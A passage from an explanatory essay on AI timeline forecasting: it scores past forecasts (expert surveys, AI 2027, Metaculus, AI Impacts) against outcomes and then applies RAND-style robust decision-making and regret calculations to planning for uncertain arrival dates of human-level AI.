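| Survey of 421 | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey of 421 | Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey of 421 | Using a computer (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey of 421 | Hacking contests (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey of 421 | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
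| Panel's experts, 2025 | FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Panel's experts, late 2025 | Hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro), end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

On the programming test, the experts' five-year forecast came true almost at once. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 questions, so a score of 33% meant five correct answers, and that four earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The newer models were better, but the jump in the score exaggerated the improvement.

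The 421 forecasters did well on benchmarks, though some of their forecasts were too high and others too low. They followed AI closely and were forecasting only a year ahead. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They did worse on questions other than benchmarks. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure, and they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

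The survey gives little reason to put more trust in people who expect human-level AI soon. Those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly less. Similarly, in the tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no relation to how dangerous people thought the rest of the century would be. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores very well and still have no special insight into what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil puts less weight on benchmarks as evidence of how near human-level AI is.

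Todd's own record shows that a well-informed forecaster can still underestimate the pace of progress. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how scores rise on a hard test, where going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A score that has barely moved may therefore be about to rise quickly.

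### Scoring AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Many readers thought the timeline was absurdly fast. Because the story gave dates and numbers, people can compare it with what happened.

*Checking in on AI-2027* found in September 2025 that the world was about a month behind the AI 2027 story. A reader replied that a month's delay on predictions four months old meant that progress was 20% to 25% slower than in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the measurable part of progress in 2025 at about 65% of the story's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026. They got the original figure by averaging within each category of prediction before combining the categories. A plain average over individual predictions would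 have given 75%. By October, Todd was quoting 70% to 90%.

These percentages translate into dates. The year 2027 began 21 months after publication and will end 33 months after it:

at 65% of the pace: 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029

at 75% of the pace: 28 months and 44 months, or August 2027 to December 2028

So the story was too fast, but by much less than most forecasts were too slow. It was too slow on revenue, putting the leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd notes that the story described the course of events its creators thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so they should have expected reality to lag behind it.

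Then METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out what that implies for AI's own contribution:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times the old speed

The story doesn't reach that speed-up until five months later. AI research is therefore ahead of the story on the process that drives its plot, but behind it on most other measures. The comparison rests on METR's very uncertain estimate for one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that several leading forecasters were alarmed by it, but that even the people who fear AI most generally thought extreme dangers were more likely a few years away than a few months.

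Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that all this scoring relies on tests with clear right answers. He compares OpenAI's figures for its agents' research tasks with the story and with METR's trend. At 80% reliability, the tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either suggested, and the gap was widening. Companies choose which tasks to hand to agents, so their figures are biased too. But Naam is right that a forecast can be accurate about benchmarks and still overestimate progress on actual work, which is mainly what people want forecasts for.

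### A date that moved by decades

Metaculus's estimates for the first general AI have moved both later and earlier, although the 16-year fall between 2021 and 2023, taken alone, suggests that forecasters were steadily learning that AI was closer than they had thought. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes a Metaculus question about an AI that could pass a university entrance exam, play video games and hold a convincing conversation. The estimate began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, rose by about 15 years for no reason Alexander could find, and dropped sharply again around April 2022.

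Google had just published a paper on PaLM, showing that a system much like GPT-3 kept improving with more computing power. Some forecasters said this had removed their doubts. Others thought the estimate should have been low all along. ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised the public far more but hardly changed the estimate. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, suggested that striking news often changes forecasts indirectly, by prompting people to think harder about a question they have neglected for a year or two.

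A forecast date that falls by two decades and then rises by most of that amount must have moved too far at some point, whatever the right date is. Still, when Vasco Grilo compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession, the forecasters did clearly better, both overall and on the 56 questions about AI. Their advantage on AI was about 70% as large as their advantage overall. Most of those questions had answers within a year or two, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. They have had no such feedback on the date of general AI.

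### Were the ranges too narrow?

A forecaster can get the median wrong without making a mistake, as long as the truth falls inside the stated range about as often as it should. AI Impacts also asks researchers in its surveys when AI will reach particular milestones, such as writing a good school essay, which makes it possible to check their forecasts. Alexander compared the answers with events up to early 2023.

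The 2016 answers held up very well. Researchers predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their range. That was *Angry Birds*, at which AI still couldn't beat the best human players. The 2022 answers, from a similar group asked the same questions, did badly. Nine milestones had been reached, all sooner than researchers expected, and eight came before the year by which they had given even a 10% chance. Some of the nine had already been reached when the organisers asked. ChatGPT met five milestones three months after the survey ended, though researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

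Eight out of nine overstates the failure, because any milestone reached within months of a survey is bound to look early. It is fairer to compare the eight with all 32 milestones. If the ranges had been the right width, about three of the 32 would have come before their 10% year, but eight already had. The ranges were therefore too narrow at the early end, even if every remaining milestone were to arrive exactly on time.

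Alexander thinks the two surveys differ because people turn a feeling about how hard a milestone is into a familiar number of years. Charles Platt had similarly observed that forecasts always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone got only three years closer. It would have got six years closer if researchers had learned nothing new and kept to their dates, and no closer if they had always given the same number of years.

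The habit of always predicting "about twenty years" can produce errors in both directions, because the forecast is too early while the real wait is much longer and too late once it is shorter. The same habit could therefore have made Simon's generation too early and the researchers of 2022 too late, even if nobody had become more pessimistic.

### Which way to correct

Alexander warned readers against adjusting current forecasts to correct for past errors. People who expect a long wait argue that the true date must be later because forecasters fall for hype, while people who expect a short one argue that it must be earlier because forecasters always assume things will stay as they are. He thought forecasters had usually considered both biases already, and that a reader's quick adjustment would make their estimates worse. In 2023 he recommended planning for human-level AI 10 to 40 years away,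 with a wide margin on both sides.

How accurate forecasters look also depends on which predictions are scored. AI Forecast Ledger picks the loudest public predictions, and by September 2026 only one of the five it could settle had come true, the one about a mathematics gold medal. The misses included claims by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about what AI would do by the end of 2025. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions for the coming year, and it counts 33 of the 69 made between 2018 and 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Todd looked mostly at surveys and panels, and found that almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated the speed of progress. He suggests that what those company heads promise in six months tends to arrive in six to eighteen.

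The record justifies making the ranges wider, whichever side one takes. It also gives a limited reason to move some recent forecasts earlier. The panel whose experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, has repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. Experts who chose 2050 because they expected slow progress on such tests should now give an earlier date, but those who doubted that the tests measure what matters have much less reason to change.

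The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

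## How to plan when the date is unknown

A government deciding whether to hire people who can test AI systems can't wait for forecasters to agree on when human-level AI will arrive, because they may still disagree when it does. In the early 2000s, researchers at RAND developed a method for making decisions under this kind of uncertainty, though they had economic growth and the environment in mind rather than AI.

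### Plans that do tolerably in most futures

The standard way to analyse a decision is to give each outcome a probability and choose the plan with the best average result. Lempert, Popper and Bankes thought this was unsafe under deep uncertainty, because a plan tuned to the best guess may fail when the guess is wrong (*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, 2003). Their definition of deep uncertainty also includes cases where people can't agree on how good or bad the outcomes would be.

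In one method, analysts list the actions available now, the uncertain factors nobody controls, how these might interact, and the standards different people would use to judge the results. A computer combines them into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each pairing one plan with one guess about how the world works. The analysts look for a robust plan, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of scenarios and by most people's standards. The computer then searches for scenarios in which that plan does badly, and the analysts revise the plan and test it again.

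A planner can compare plans by their regret, which is the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the result of the best plan for that future.

Robust plans often include rules for changing course. When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development in the 21st century, they found that no fixed plan was robust, whether it stayed on the current course or made a crash effort. The plan they settled on had a "safety valve". *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes the safety valve for climate policy as a mechanism that ensures emissions fall without costing too much.

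### A small worked decision

Suppose preparing for human-level AI costs 10, no matter when the AI arrives. Being unprepared causes a loss of 100 if it arrives early and no loss if it arrives late. Assume for now that preparation prevents the whole loss.

| Plan | Cost if AI is early | Cost if AI is late | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Don't prepare | 100 | 0 | 90 |

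Suppose preparing takes 10 units of resources and prevents a loss of 100 units if human-level AI arrives early. If p is the chance of early arrival, the expected loss from not preparing is 100p, so preparing is the better bet once p is above 10%. Someone who refuses to estimate p can instead compare the worst-case regret of each choice. Preparing wastes at most 10 units, while not preparing can lose 90 more than necessary.

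More generally, preparing is better on average when

p > cost of preparing ÷ (harm × share of the harm prevented)

The result changes if preparation costs more or does less good.

| Cost of preparing | Harm prevented | Prepare if p is above | Worst regret if prepared | Worst regret if unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 30 | All | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| 10 | Half | 20% | 10 | 40 |
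| 30 | Half | 60% | 30 | 20 |

In the last row, not preparing has the smaller worst regret. Comparing regrets doesn't really avoid the need for a probability, either. With two plans and two futures, choosing the plan with the smaller worst regret always gives the same answer as assuming that early arrival is 50% likely, so someone with good evidence that it is much less likely has a reason to reject the rule.

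People can agree on a plan without agreeing on a date. In the first row, a forecaster who gives early arrival a 15% chance and one who gives it 80% should both prepare. Davidson's isolated person, who gives human-level AI a 2.6% chance of arriving in the next ten years, should not prepare.

Preparation also takes time. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years and about a 20% chance within five. If "early" means within five years and the preparation takes three, about half of the early arrivals come before it is ready. The preparation then prevents only half the harm on average, so the threshold rises to 20%, which is Ord's probability of an early arrival. On these figures, a three-year preparation that costs 10 is only just worthwhile, while a faster one at the same cost would clearly be worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations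 they recommend might not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. They conclude that people should begin immediately and prioritize the quickest ones.

### Waiting for a sign

A third plan is to spend 1 on watching for signs of early arrival, and to prepare in a hurry, at a cost of 15, if they appear. If 80% of early arrivals give enough warning, the average cost is

1 + p × (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 100) = 1 + 32p

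If we ignore false alarms, waiting for a sign before preparing has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when the chance of early arrival is above about 1.5%, and a lower expected loss than preparing now when that chance is below 28%. If only half of early arrivals give enough warning, the upper limit falls to about 16%. Someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance would therefore do better to wait for a sign if the limit is 28% and to prepare now if it is 16%.

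The plan depends on getting a warning. If none comes, it costs 101, slightly more than doing nothing. In his Forethought essay, Ord says the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until events are upon us, when only rushed measures will be possible. Yudkowsky similarly argues that there will be no fire alarm. Anyone who intends to wait needs to choose signs that will appear early enough and that people will recognise.

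### RAND's advice on human-level AI

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they could do the same for an early arrival of human-level AI. Forecasts would also be more useful if forecasters estimated how the date would change under different policies. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

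The right time to act depends on the kind of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts. Governments can wait until displacement is visible before helping displaced workers, but they have to start setting up the funds and programmes beforehand because that takes years.

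The RAND advice also includes setting concrete triggers for reassessment. For example, planners should revise the assumptions behind later dates if AI can complete, on its own, software projects that take several weeks, or if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

Yet the same publication warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger requires a review but leaves the response open, though the review may change nothing if it doesn't commit anyone to act.

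### Has AI reached the triggers?

Whether AI has reached the software trigger depends on which projects count. Redwood Research has found that AI can often complete very large programming tasks if the results are easy to check, so it has probably reached the trigger for projects of that kind. The evidence is weaker for ordinary work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the intern works under human direction, and over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Work that appears finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

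The research trigger is harder to judge. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours can't be compared directly with the 50% threshold, because it covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers handed over 40% of their work and agents completed half of that, AI would have automated only 20% of the research.

Other measures give very different answers. In mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, or about three-quarters of all working time. AI has therefore passed the trigger at that company if the measure is hours worked, but it is nowhere near the trigger if the measure is decisions, because high-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents produced. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a 2024 model and a mid-career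 human engineer. That suggests agents have become very useful, but it doesn't measure the share of research they have automated.

A planner who had adopted both triggers in early 2026 should have held the review by now. AI has met the software trigger, and at one company the research trigger, under one reasonable interpretation of each. Planners could write better triggers by specifying what kind of work counts, how often AI must succeed and how much human help is allowed.

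On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The restriction shifted research to other models much more than it reduced the total amount, so a planner who wants to slow research down needs a different response.

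### Working for an early date and a late one

Ord thinks uncertainty about the date supports two kinds of work. The first is hedging against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. He wants governments, universities and charities to put more effort into the early scenarios than their probability alone would justify.

Slow work, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students, pays off only if AI takes longer to arrive. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. With a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it only has to be 25% more valuable than the best quick project to be worth choosing. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

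The result depends on the forecast. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a book begun in 2026 would keep less than half of its value, so it would have to be more than twice as good as the quick project to be the better choice. Some books would still meet that requirement, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

If human-level AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035 there will be another American president, and there may be different leading companies and a Chinese chip industry strong enough to make export controls useless. Ord concludes that people preparing for a late arrival should avoid plans that depend on today's politicians and companies.

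Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the Forethought essay, agreed with much of it but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He also thought effort achieves more in early scenarios, which are riskier, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. Most work aimed at an early date will still be useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at a late date is often no help if it comes early.

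Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much people could achieve if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than by 2027, largely because a few people would be less likely to seize most of the power. If the figure is 50%, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

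Experienced researchers and officials may well be able to cut the risk by that much more if automation comes early, because they can start at once. Donors probably can't, since large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Their resources may also grow. If they grew by 10% to 25% a year, as the effective altruism movement has, they would be two to six times as large after eight years. The best date to plan for therefore depends partly on what a person can offer, even among people who share a forecast.

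### Plans that need no date

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think attention to dates is mostly wasted. They argue that a plan that changes with each new forecast is too fragile, and that people should find one that works whenever AI arrives. They also complain that people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 for quicker, worse ones, overlooking what the good projects would achieve before then.

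They are right about plans that are effective and have few drawbacks. If preparing cost 1 in the worked example and prevented all the harm, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%, and hardly anyone would need to argue about the date. But a long pause would also delay whatever good AI can do, and the greater a plan's drawbacks, the more its value depends on the probability. The date matters even to a campaign with a fixed aim, which has to decide how fast to spend its money and which politicians to approach, and to a student choosing between a doctorate and a job.

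Another objection is that a portfolio spreads effort too thinly. Suppose an early plan and a late plan each need ten people to achieve anything, and an organisation has twelve. Splitting them evenly would achieve nothing whether AI arrives early or late, so the organisation should pick one plan. But if the first few people on each plan do the most good, splitting the staff makes sense.

Ord can accept this, because his portfolio is for the whole community working on the problem. Each person or organisation can specialise while funders and career advisers monitor the overall balance. Someone already working at a leading AI company is well placed to prepare for an early date, and a school pupil for a late one, even if they agree on the probabilities. The objection is more serious when there is only one actor, such as a small country with a single team of AI specialists.

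### Equal ignorance and unequal costs

Nobody has strong evidence for an early arrival or for a very late one, but wrongly expecting one may do more harm than wrongly expecting the other. In the worked example, wrongly expecting early arrival wastes 10 units, while wrongly expecting late arrival loses an extra 90. With those figures, someone who thinks early arrival is 15% likely should prepare, even though they expect the preparation to prove unnecessary.

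The unequal costs are a reason to prepare, but they are not evidence about the date, because the harm to an unprepared world has no bearing on how hard the software problem is. A person who raises the probability "to be safe" counts that harm twice, since the calculation already includes it. Suppose preparing costs 10 and being unprepared would mean a loss of 100. If her evidence supports a probability of 5% but she uses 15%, she will spend 10 to avoid an average loss of 5.

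The inflated figure will also mislead her in decisions where overestimating the chance of early arrival does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose her evidence supports a 20% chance that AI arrives before a book can have any effect, and the book would otherwise be worth twice as much as her best quick project. The book's expected value is then 1.6 times that of the quick project, so she should write it. If she has raised the figure to 60% out of caution, the book seems to be worth only 0.8 times as much as the quick project, and she gives up the better option. She can avoid this by using the probability her evidence supports in both kinds of decision.

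The safe uncertainty fallacy is the opposite mistake of treating ignorance about the date as a reason not to prepare. But an appeal to unequal costs can also go too far. Sarma and colleagues point out that it can justify almost any spending, because someone can defend each extra precaution by mentioning a catastrophe. The costs of caution are also easy to miss. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. If such losses raise the cost of preparing from 10 to 30, the threshold rises from 10% to 30%, and preparing is no longer worthwhile for someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance. A team that tests AI systems has few of these hidden costs and is useful whenever human-level AI arrives, so it is much easier to justify than strict rules that make sense only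 if it arrives soon.
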